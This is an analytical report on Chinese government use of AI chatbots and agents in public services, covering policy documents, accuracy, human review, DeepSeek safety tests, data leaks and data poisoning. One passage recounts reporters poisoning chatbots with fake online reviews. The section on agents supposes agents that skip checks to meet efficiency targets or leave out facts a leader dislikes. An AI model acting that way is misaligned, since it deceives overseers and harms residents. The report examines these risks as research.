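On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and eight other departments, including the two bodies behind the 2025 Guidelines, released a separate policy for city administration, *Opinions on Implementing the "AI Plus Urban Governance" Initiative* (2026), dated 19 November. By 2030, the departments want a group of flagship projects and "urban governance agents" built on technology under Chinese control, but they gave no number for either. Selected cities will run pilots, and the departments encouraged local governments to look for venture and private capital,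 as Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) also reported.

For public services, the nine departments want AI to help take in applications, review required documents, check content and warn of risks. They also want more sensors across cities, under a slogan about watching from the sky, checking on the ground and managing online. The same policy covers public security, where they propose using AI to monitor safety in cities and analyse cases and incidents.

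The nine departments required safety assessments of specialised models under existing national rules and a system for filing algorithms. They also called for monitoring, ethical oversight and emergency procedures, and told authorities to spend within their means and strictly control the approval of smart-city projects. Their text has no clause on human review and does not mention the 2025 Guidelines by name. The earlier safeguards still apply, since the Guidelines address government departments at all levels, but a city official working only from the new text would not find them.

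The nine departments also told local governments to count the results of "high-value" AI uses in the relevant evaluations. Officials' performance assessments already encourage them to launch projects, and this requirement could strengthen that incentive, even though it covers results rather than launches.

The largest cities also have an earlier deadline. Under the national smart-city action plan of October 2025, they are to take the lead in putting "city large models" into use by the end of 2027. Cities without provincial-level status, such as Guangzhou, would still have to follow their province's requirements for government models.

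### Standards and Beijing's draft plan

Much of this policy relies on technical standards. The two bodies requested standards for government models in 2025, and the agent opinions of May 2026 called for a framework covering data exchange, quality evaluation, security and certification, with early work on the interfaces between agents and other software. Common interfaces would let a city change suppliers more easily or connect an agent to another department's system. Checking whether the agent's answers are right would still require an agreed set of test questions and a way to mark them.

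Beijing's draft *Action Plan for Digital and Intelligent Government Services* (2026–2027) is an example of how a city turns national documents into specific tasks. The municipal government proposed a single knowledge base for public services, with rules for collecting, labelling and updating its contents. The city would then introduce advisory agents for particular fields in batches and upgrade its apps, government websites and hotline together. Software would pre-fill forms, and AI would help staff verify documents and identify the key points for an approval. This order makes sense because an agent can give current advice only if the rules it reads are up to date.

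In its drafting note, the municipal services and data bureau cited the AI Plus Opinions as a basis for the plan. It listed 19 tasks and reported consulting districts, city departments, experts, legislators and representatives of residents and businesses. The bureau also planned to monitor service quality continuously, using data the systems collect instead of user surveys. Such data can show that an application stalled or took too long, but they are less likely to show that a resident left believing wrong advice.

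The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to enhance one-stop government services* (2026) describes a draft plan to give more companies benefits without requiring an application. This would save eligible firms time, but it raises a similar difficulty. If a model helps to identify eligible firms, any firm it misses will receive neither the money nor a refusal letter, and may not learn that it qualified.

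## Evidence and argument on reliability and security

The 2025 Guidelines leave each department to decide how accurate its chatbot must be. Following a single question through such a system can show what could go wrong.

### How a wrong answer reaches a resident

Suppose that on 1 July a city extends a childcare benefit from children under three to children under six. In August the parent of a four-year-old asks the city's chatbot whether the family qualifies. The chatbot first searches its store of official documents. If staff added the new notice without removing the old one, the search may return the old one. The model will then tell the parent, clearly and politely, that the family does not qualify, based on a genuine but outdated government document.

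The model may invent a rule at the next step, when it drafts its answer. The search may find the new notice, but the notice may not mention families who have just moved from another province. The model may then add a condition that is common in such schemes, such as a year's residence. In their December 2025 report, the CAICT and Peking University researchers traced such errors to the way models produce text from statistical patterns, without real causal understanding. They also said that a small change in a prompt can produce a contradictory answer to the same question, so two parents in the same position could get different advice. They were also worried about legal wording, where "may" and "must not" lead to opposite results.

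The researchers propose requiring retrieval-augmented generation for every answer, using a current, authoritative store and rules that staff can trace. This helps more with invented rules than with outdated ones, because staff can trace an old notice too. They therefore want a dedicated team to maintain the documents and track versions. They acknowledge that updates can be slow because staff need authorisation to use sensitive government data.

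Baoshan district in Shanghai reported that its assistant had a "hit rate" of 98% and an accuracy of 90%, and had handled 35,000 conversation turns by November 2025. If each turn contained one answer, about 3,500 answers were wrong. The gap between the two rates suggests that finding some relevant text is easier than giving the right answer, although the district did not define either term.

### Whether human review is enough

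The usual answer to these worries is to have an official check each draft, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them (5%) are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty drafts, 10 still get through. Review has cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, but an office that sends 10,000 such replies a day would still mislead 100 people.

Reviewers will also catch some errors more easily than others. If 30 of the 50 faulty drafts contain invented rules and 20 contain outdated ones, experienced staff might spot 29 of the invented rules but only 11 of the outdated ones, which they may remember as correct. The catch rate is still 80%, but nine of the ten errors that get through are outdated rules. A second reviewer who remembers the same old rules would catch few of these errors, but clearing old notices out of the document store could prevent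 most of them.

Review also takes up some of the time that officials save on drafting. At three minutes each, 1,000 drafts take 50 hours to check. If an office allows one minute instead, its reviewers might catch only half the errors, and 25 faulty drafts would go out. CAICT and Peking University warned of officials who sign without thinking, and wanted performance assessments to cover the quality of human checks as well as gains in speed. All of these figures apply only if a person reads the draft, which the 2025 Guidelines do not require for every reply to the public.

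Supporters can fairly answer that human staff make mistakes too, and that offices have rarely checked for them. A Guangdong company that supplies software for government hotlines reported that its customers' quality inspectors had checked less than 5% of calls, and that its large-model system now reviews how staff handle all of them. The company did not report how many bad calls the system misses, so these figures do not measure how well it checks.

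### Two tests of DeepSeek's models

Researchers have tested the models more openly than governments have tested their services. In February 2025 a team at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, evaluated DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, in Chinese (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). The team used a set of questions based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI. It gave the models multiple-choice questions about risky content, and also recorded how often they refused risky requests and how often they produced something harmful in response. It compared the results with those of older Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series.

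| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Best of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all topics: correct | 71.4% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Discrimination: correct | 50.2% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| "Violation of values": correct | 64.9% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Requirements for specific services: correct | 95.0% | 88.9% | 95.0% |
| Risky requests: refused | 67.6% | 59.8% | 77.7% |
| Risky requests: harmful answer | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

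R1, which many local governments had just installed, scored almost 13 points below V3 on the multiple-choice questions. Its weakness on discrimination matters for offices that decide on benefits or penalties. Yet R1 gave no harmful answers to the risky requests. Zhang and colleagues contrasted their work with an English-language test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. How safe a model appears evidently depends on the prompts and the scoring.

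Some of the questions test political conformity. One asks whether a person who posts "evidence" that Ren'ai Reef, in the South China Sea, belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. The expected answer is yes, but V3 chose no, and R1 set out China's claim to the reef without choosing an option. Asked which act might promote extremism, both DeepSeek models picked the option about *not* making and spreading violent extremist videos. This error is more worrying for a benefits office, because a model that overlooks a "not" could mistake a prohibition for a permission.

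The second test was for missing information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored, and added 20 topics unconnected with China for comparison. In February and March 2025 they asked R1 to comment on each topic in Chinese, using DeepSeek's own online service. R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, so the researchers could check whether a subject that appeared in the reasoning was missing from the answer.

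The service refused to answer or returned nothing for 12 topics. For another 72, about 11%, its reasoning contained key words from the question but its answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison topics. The omissions were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and the researchers found none on technology or rural and environmental issues. A resident might therefore encounter an omission when asking how to complain about a court, but probably not when asking how to renew a licence.

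The method can misjudge an answer that addresses a subject without repeating its key words, and 20 foreign topics are too few for a firm comparison. Qiu and colleagues also tested the full model through DeepSeek's service, where the company may apply its own filters, rather than a copy running on a government's computers. They noted that an earlier study of smaller models derived from R1 had found far more censorship, so the size and version that an office installs may affect how much the model censors.

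Neither test measured the error rate of a government service. A service combines the model with documents, instructions, filters and perhaps a reviewer, and residents ask different questions from testers. A model that failed half the discrimination questions might still answer almost every query about parking permits correctly. Even a perfect safety score would not prevent wrong answers if the model's only source were an outdated rule. Both tests also cover only models released by January 2025, so an office that has since changed models cannot assume that its new one is better or worse on these points.

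### Leaks and poorly protected servers

With local deployment, the government becomes responsible for protecting the server. In *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, the security company NSFOCUS counted five major data breaches involving large models worldwide in January and February 2025. The breaches exposed chat histories and login credentials, among other data. NSFOCUS linked the growing risk to companies rushing to run open models on their own machines. Chinese local governments were doing the same in those weeks, although NSFOCUS wrote only about businesses.

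Chat histories are particularly sensitive because a resident may describe an illness or a family dispute to a benefits assistant, and an official may paste in an unfinished policy. A breach of an AI agent could do more harm because the agent needs access to other systems. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (April 2026) reported that the national vulnerability database had recorded a jump in AI-related flaws within ten days in late March. The authorities continued to worry about flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent program.

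Government data may also leak through contractors. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about "relay services", intermediaries that give people in China access to foreign models which their makers do not officially offer there. The ministry feared leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). More Chinese developers were using these services at the time. If a developer used one while writing software for a city, government code or test records could reach an unknown intermediary even if the city's own model ran locally.

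The technical response is to limit what each system and person can see, which reduces the damage a careless employee or stolen password can cause. CAICT and Peking University recommended a single controlled gateway between an agent and government databases, with a log of every request. Daqiao, a subdistrict of Shanghai, reported that its assistant hides identity and telephone numbers during processing and restricts access by job.

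### False data

In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security called contaminated training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). Science and Technology Daily (2025) cited research in which false text making up 0.01% of a model's training data raised its harmful output by 11.2%, and a tenth of that amount still raised it by 7.2%. A city that downloads a finished model inherits any such contamination and has little means of finding it.

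The ministry returned to the subject on 21 April 2026, warning about deliberate "data poisoning", the planting of false material for models to absorb. It described a hidden industry and said that hostile forces abroad were using the technique to spread rumours, according to the trade outlet Datayuan in *Solving AI Data "Poisoning" Is Urgent* (2026). A month earlier, state television reporters had shown how the industry works by inventing a smart wristband with impossible features and having dozens of fake reviews published online. Within hours or days, several leading Chinese chatbots were recommending the wristband.

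That demonstration applies directly to assistants that search the open web. An assistant that answers only from documents chosen by officials is much harder for an outsider to mislead, which is a good argument for closed document stores. But a closed store does not protect against the people who fill it. In The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze*, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, pointed out that staff can also contaminate a system by entering wrong information during an update. The parent asking about childcare benefit would get the same wrong answer whether someone had planted a false document or forgotten to remove an old one.

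The government has responded mainly with enforcement. By May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration had announced a four-month campaign that covered data poisoning and the security of AI agents, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Enforcement may deter companies that sell fake reviews, but it is less effective against foreign actors and does not correct outdated files on a city's own server.

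For Chinese officials, security also includes control of political speech. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks of AI and put threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first. A department with these priorities may test its chatbot more thoroughly for forbidden opinions than for errors about benefit rules.

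### Over-reliance and responsibility

Qi's broader concern was that officials and other users would come to depend on AI for their judgement as models improved. A hacker who manipulated a model could then influence decisions without anyone suspecting an attack. Qi proposed monitoring the core data behind large models, blocking harmful content and raising an alarm when someone accesses a system in an unusual way. Qi's company sells security products and stands to gain from this advice. The proposal deals with intruders better than with over-reliance, because the alarm would not detect an official accepting a bad suggestion from AI.

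A government can also ban a use of AI altogether. In February 2025, Hunan province banned hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions, The Star reported. A ban gives up the possible benefits but does not depend on a tired reviewer noticing a mistake.

CAICT and Peking University found that responsibility for an AI system's errors can become unclear when the developer, the data supplier, the department running the system and the approving official have all contributed to a decision. They proposed that humans always bear final responsibility, under the principle that whoever uses a system answers for it. This gives citizens an identifiable person to hold responsible, but it may be unfair to an official who relied on a rule that another department failed to update. Officials who fear being blamed in this way have good reason to redo the system's work by hand.

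Disciplining an official also does little for the resident. A parent who missed a deadline because of wrong advice needs the department to accept a late application, but would first have to prove what the chatbot said. Departments must keep logs, so the evidence may exist, but the 2025 Guidelines give residents no right to see it. The researchers called for new law on liability, transparency and fair procedure, but proposed no specific remedy for wrong advice. They also wanted offices to keep human service channels for vulnerable people and high-risk matters.

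Those who favour rapid adoption reply that delay harms residents too. Daqiao reported that community workers used to spend two to three weeks telephoning and visiting elderly people to confirm their eligibility for an old-age payment, and that its assistant now does this within days. An enforcement bureau in Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area reported that it cut the average time to assess a possible violation from three hours to five seconds, and that monthly inspections of key companies fell by 54%. The bureau attributed the drop in inspections to combining several checks in one visit, which an office could do without AI. Both accounts cover speed and workload but don't report how many eligible people the system missed or how many companies it wrongly suspected.

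### Agents that decide

The Beijing bureau's system uses 11 specialised agents to analyse evidence, assess leads, help set penalties and draft documents. It tests the principle that AI only assists, because software has already selected the evidence and suggested the amount by the time an official signs the penalty.

CAICT and Peking University did not fully resolve this tension. They defined agents as able to decide independently, expected them to develop into "virtual civil servants", and described a shift from assisting tools to trusted representatives. Later in the same report, they recommended that the law treat agents purely as assisting tools in administrative decisions. The two positions are compatible if agents decide only matters that leave no room for judgement, such as whether an applicant has filled in every field, and not the size of a penalty that can vary within a range. The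 researchers did restrict automatic decisions to those made under clear rules and within authorised limits.

The researchers grouped the difficulties under reliability, feasibility and control. Agents have the reliability problems of chatbots and can compound them. If an agent needs five steps to complete an application and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will finish only about 90% of applications without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. The researchers noted that agents can lose track of earlier information in long cases, and that models trained on past decisions may repeat old discrimination on a larger scale. They identified social assistance and policing as dangerous areas, and proposed adding examples from disadvantaged groups to the training data and comparing results between groups.

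Feasibility concerns how well the software fits public administration. A department must decide, for instance, whether an agent's preliminary check can trigger the next stage of a permit application or an official must repeat the check. An agent trained for one department may be of little use to another, and building a new one each time is expensive. Officials' skills also vary, and the researchers described some who refuse to use the tools and others who trust them blindly.

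The problems of control are more speculative. An agent instructed to maximise efficiency or satisfaction might skip checks, examine documents less strictly or avoid complicated cases. An agent that learns from a leader's reactions might start leaving out unwelcome facts. Several agents, each pursuing its own target, might disrupt a service that none of them controls. The researchers presented these as risks to prepare for and cited no cases from Chinese offices. The first risk is still plausible, since human officials already respond to targets in similar ways.

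For high-risk matters they recommended mandatory human review, with several models cross-checking the results. But they wrote that manual review becomes unrealistic once agents handle cases faster and in greater numbers than people can. Their recommendation is therefore workable only if high-risk cases are few and someone identifies them correctly. If the agent sorts the cases, a serious case that it marks as routine will never reach a reviewer. An office could reduce this danger by having staff check a random sample of the routine cases, which would also let it estimate the error rate.

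### Known failures and public trust

Neither Qi's remarks reported in The Star nor the chapter on problems by CAICT and Peking University names a Chinese office whose system misled a resident or leaked a file. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Baoshan's own accuracy figure implies thousands of wrong answers, and the 2025 Guidelines do not require departments to publish their incidents. A failure may also go unrecorded because the resident believes the wrong answer.

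The only survey evidence here concerns trust in the models. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025 for *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on a five-point scale for competence and for "affective trust", such as a willingness to share their feelings with the model. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on competence (3.58 to 3.50) and led more clearly on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18).

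DeepSeek's advantage was concentrated among people who trusted the government's handling of AI. Those with high trust in government rated DeepSeek's competence at 3.81 and ChatGPT's at 3.62, while those with low trust rated the two almost equally, at 3.36 and 3.38. Huang and colleagues suggested that trust in government leads people to see a domestic model's restrictions as protection. This is possible, but they measured trust, not how people react to a restricted or mistaken answer.

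If the pattern extends to public services, the residents who trust their government most may be the least likely to question its chatbot. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers asked about DeepSeek as a general chatbot, not about a city-run assistant whose answers people may take as official. They also recruited through an online panel, their sample leaned towards young students, and everyone in it had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product, which is unusual in a country where access to ChatGPT is restricted. They questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether trust in government produces trust in DeepSeek or some other attitude produces both.
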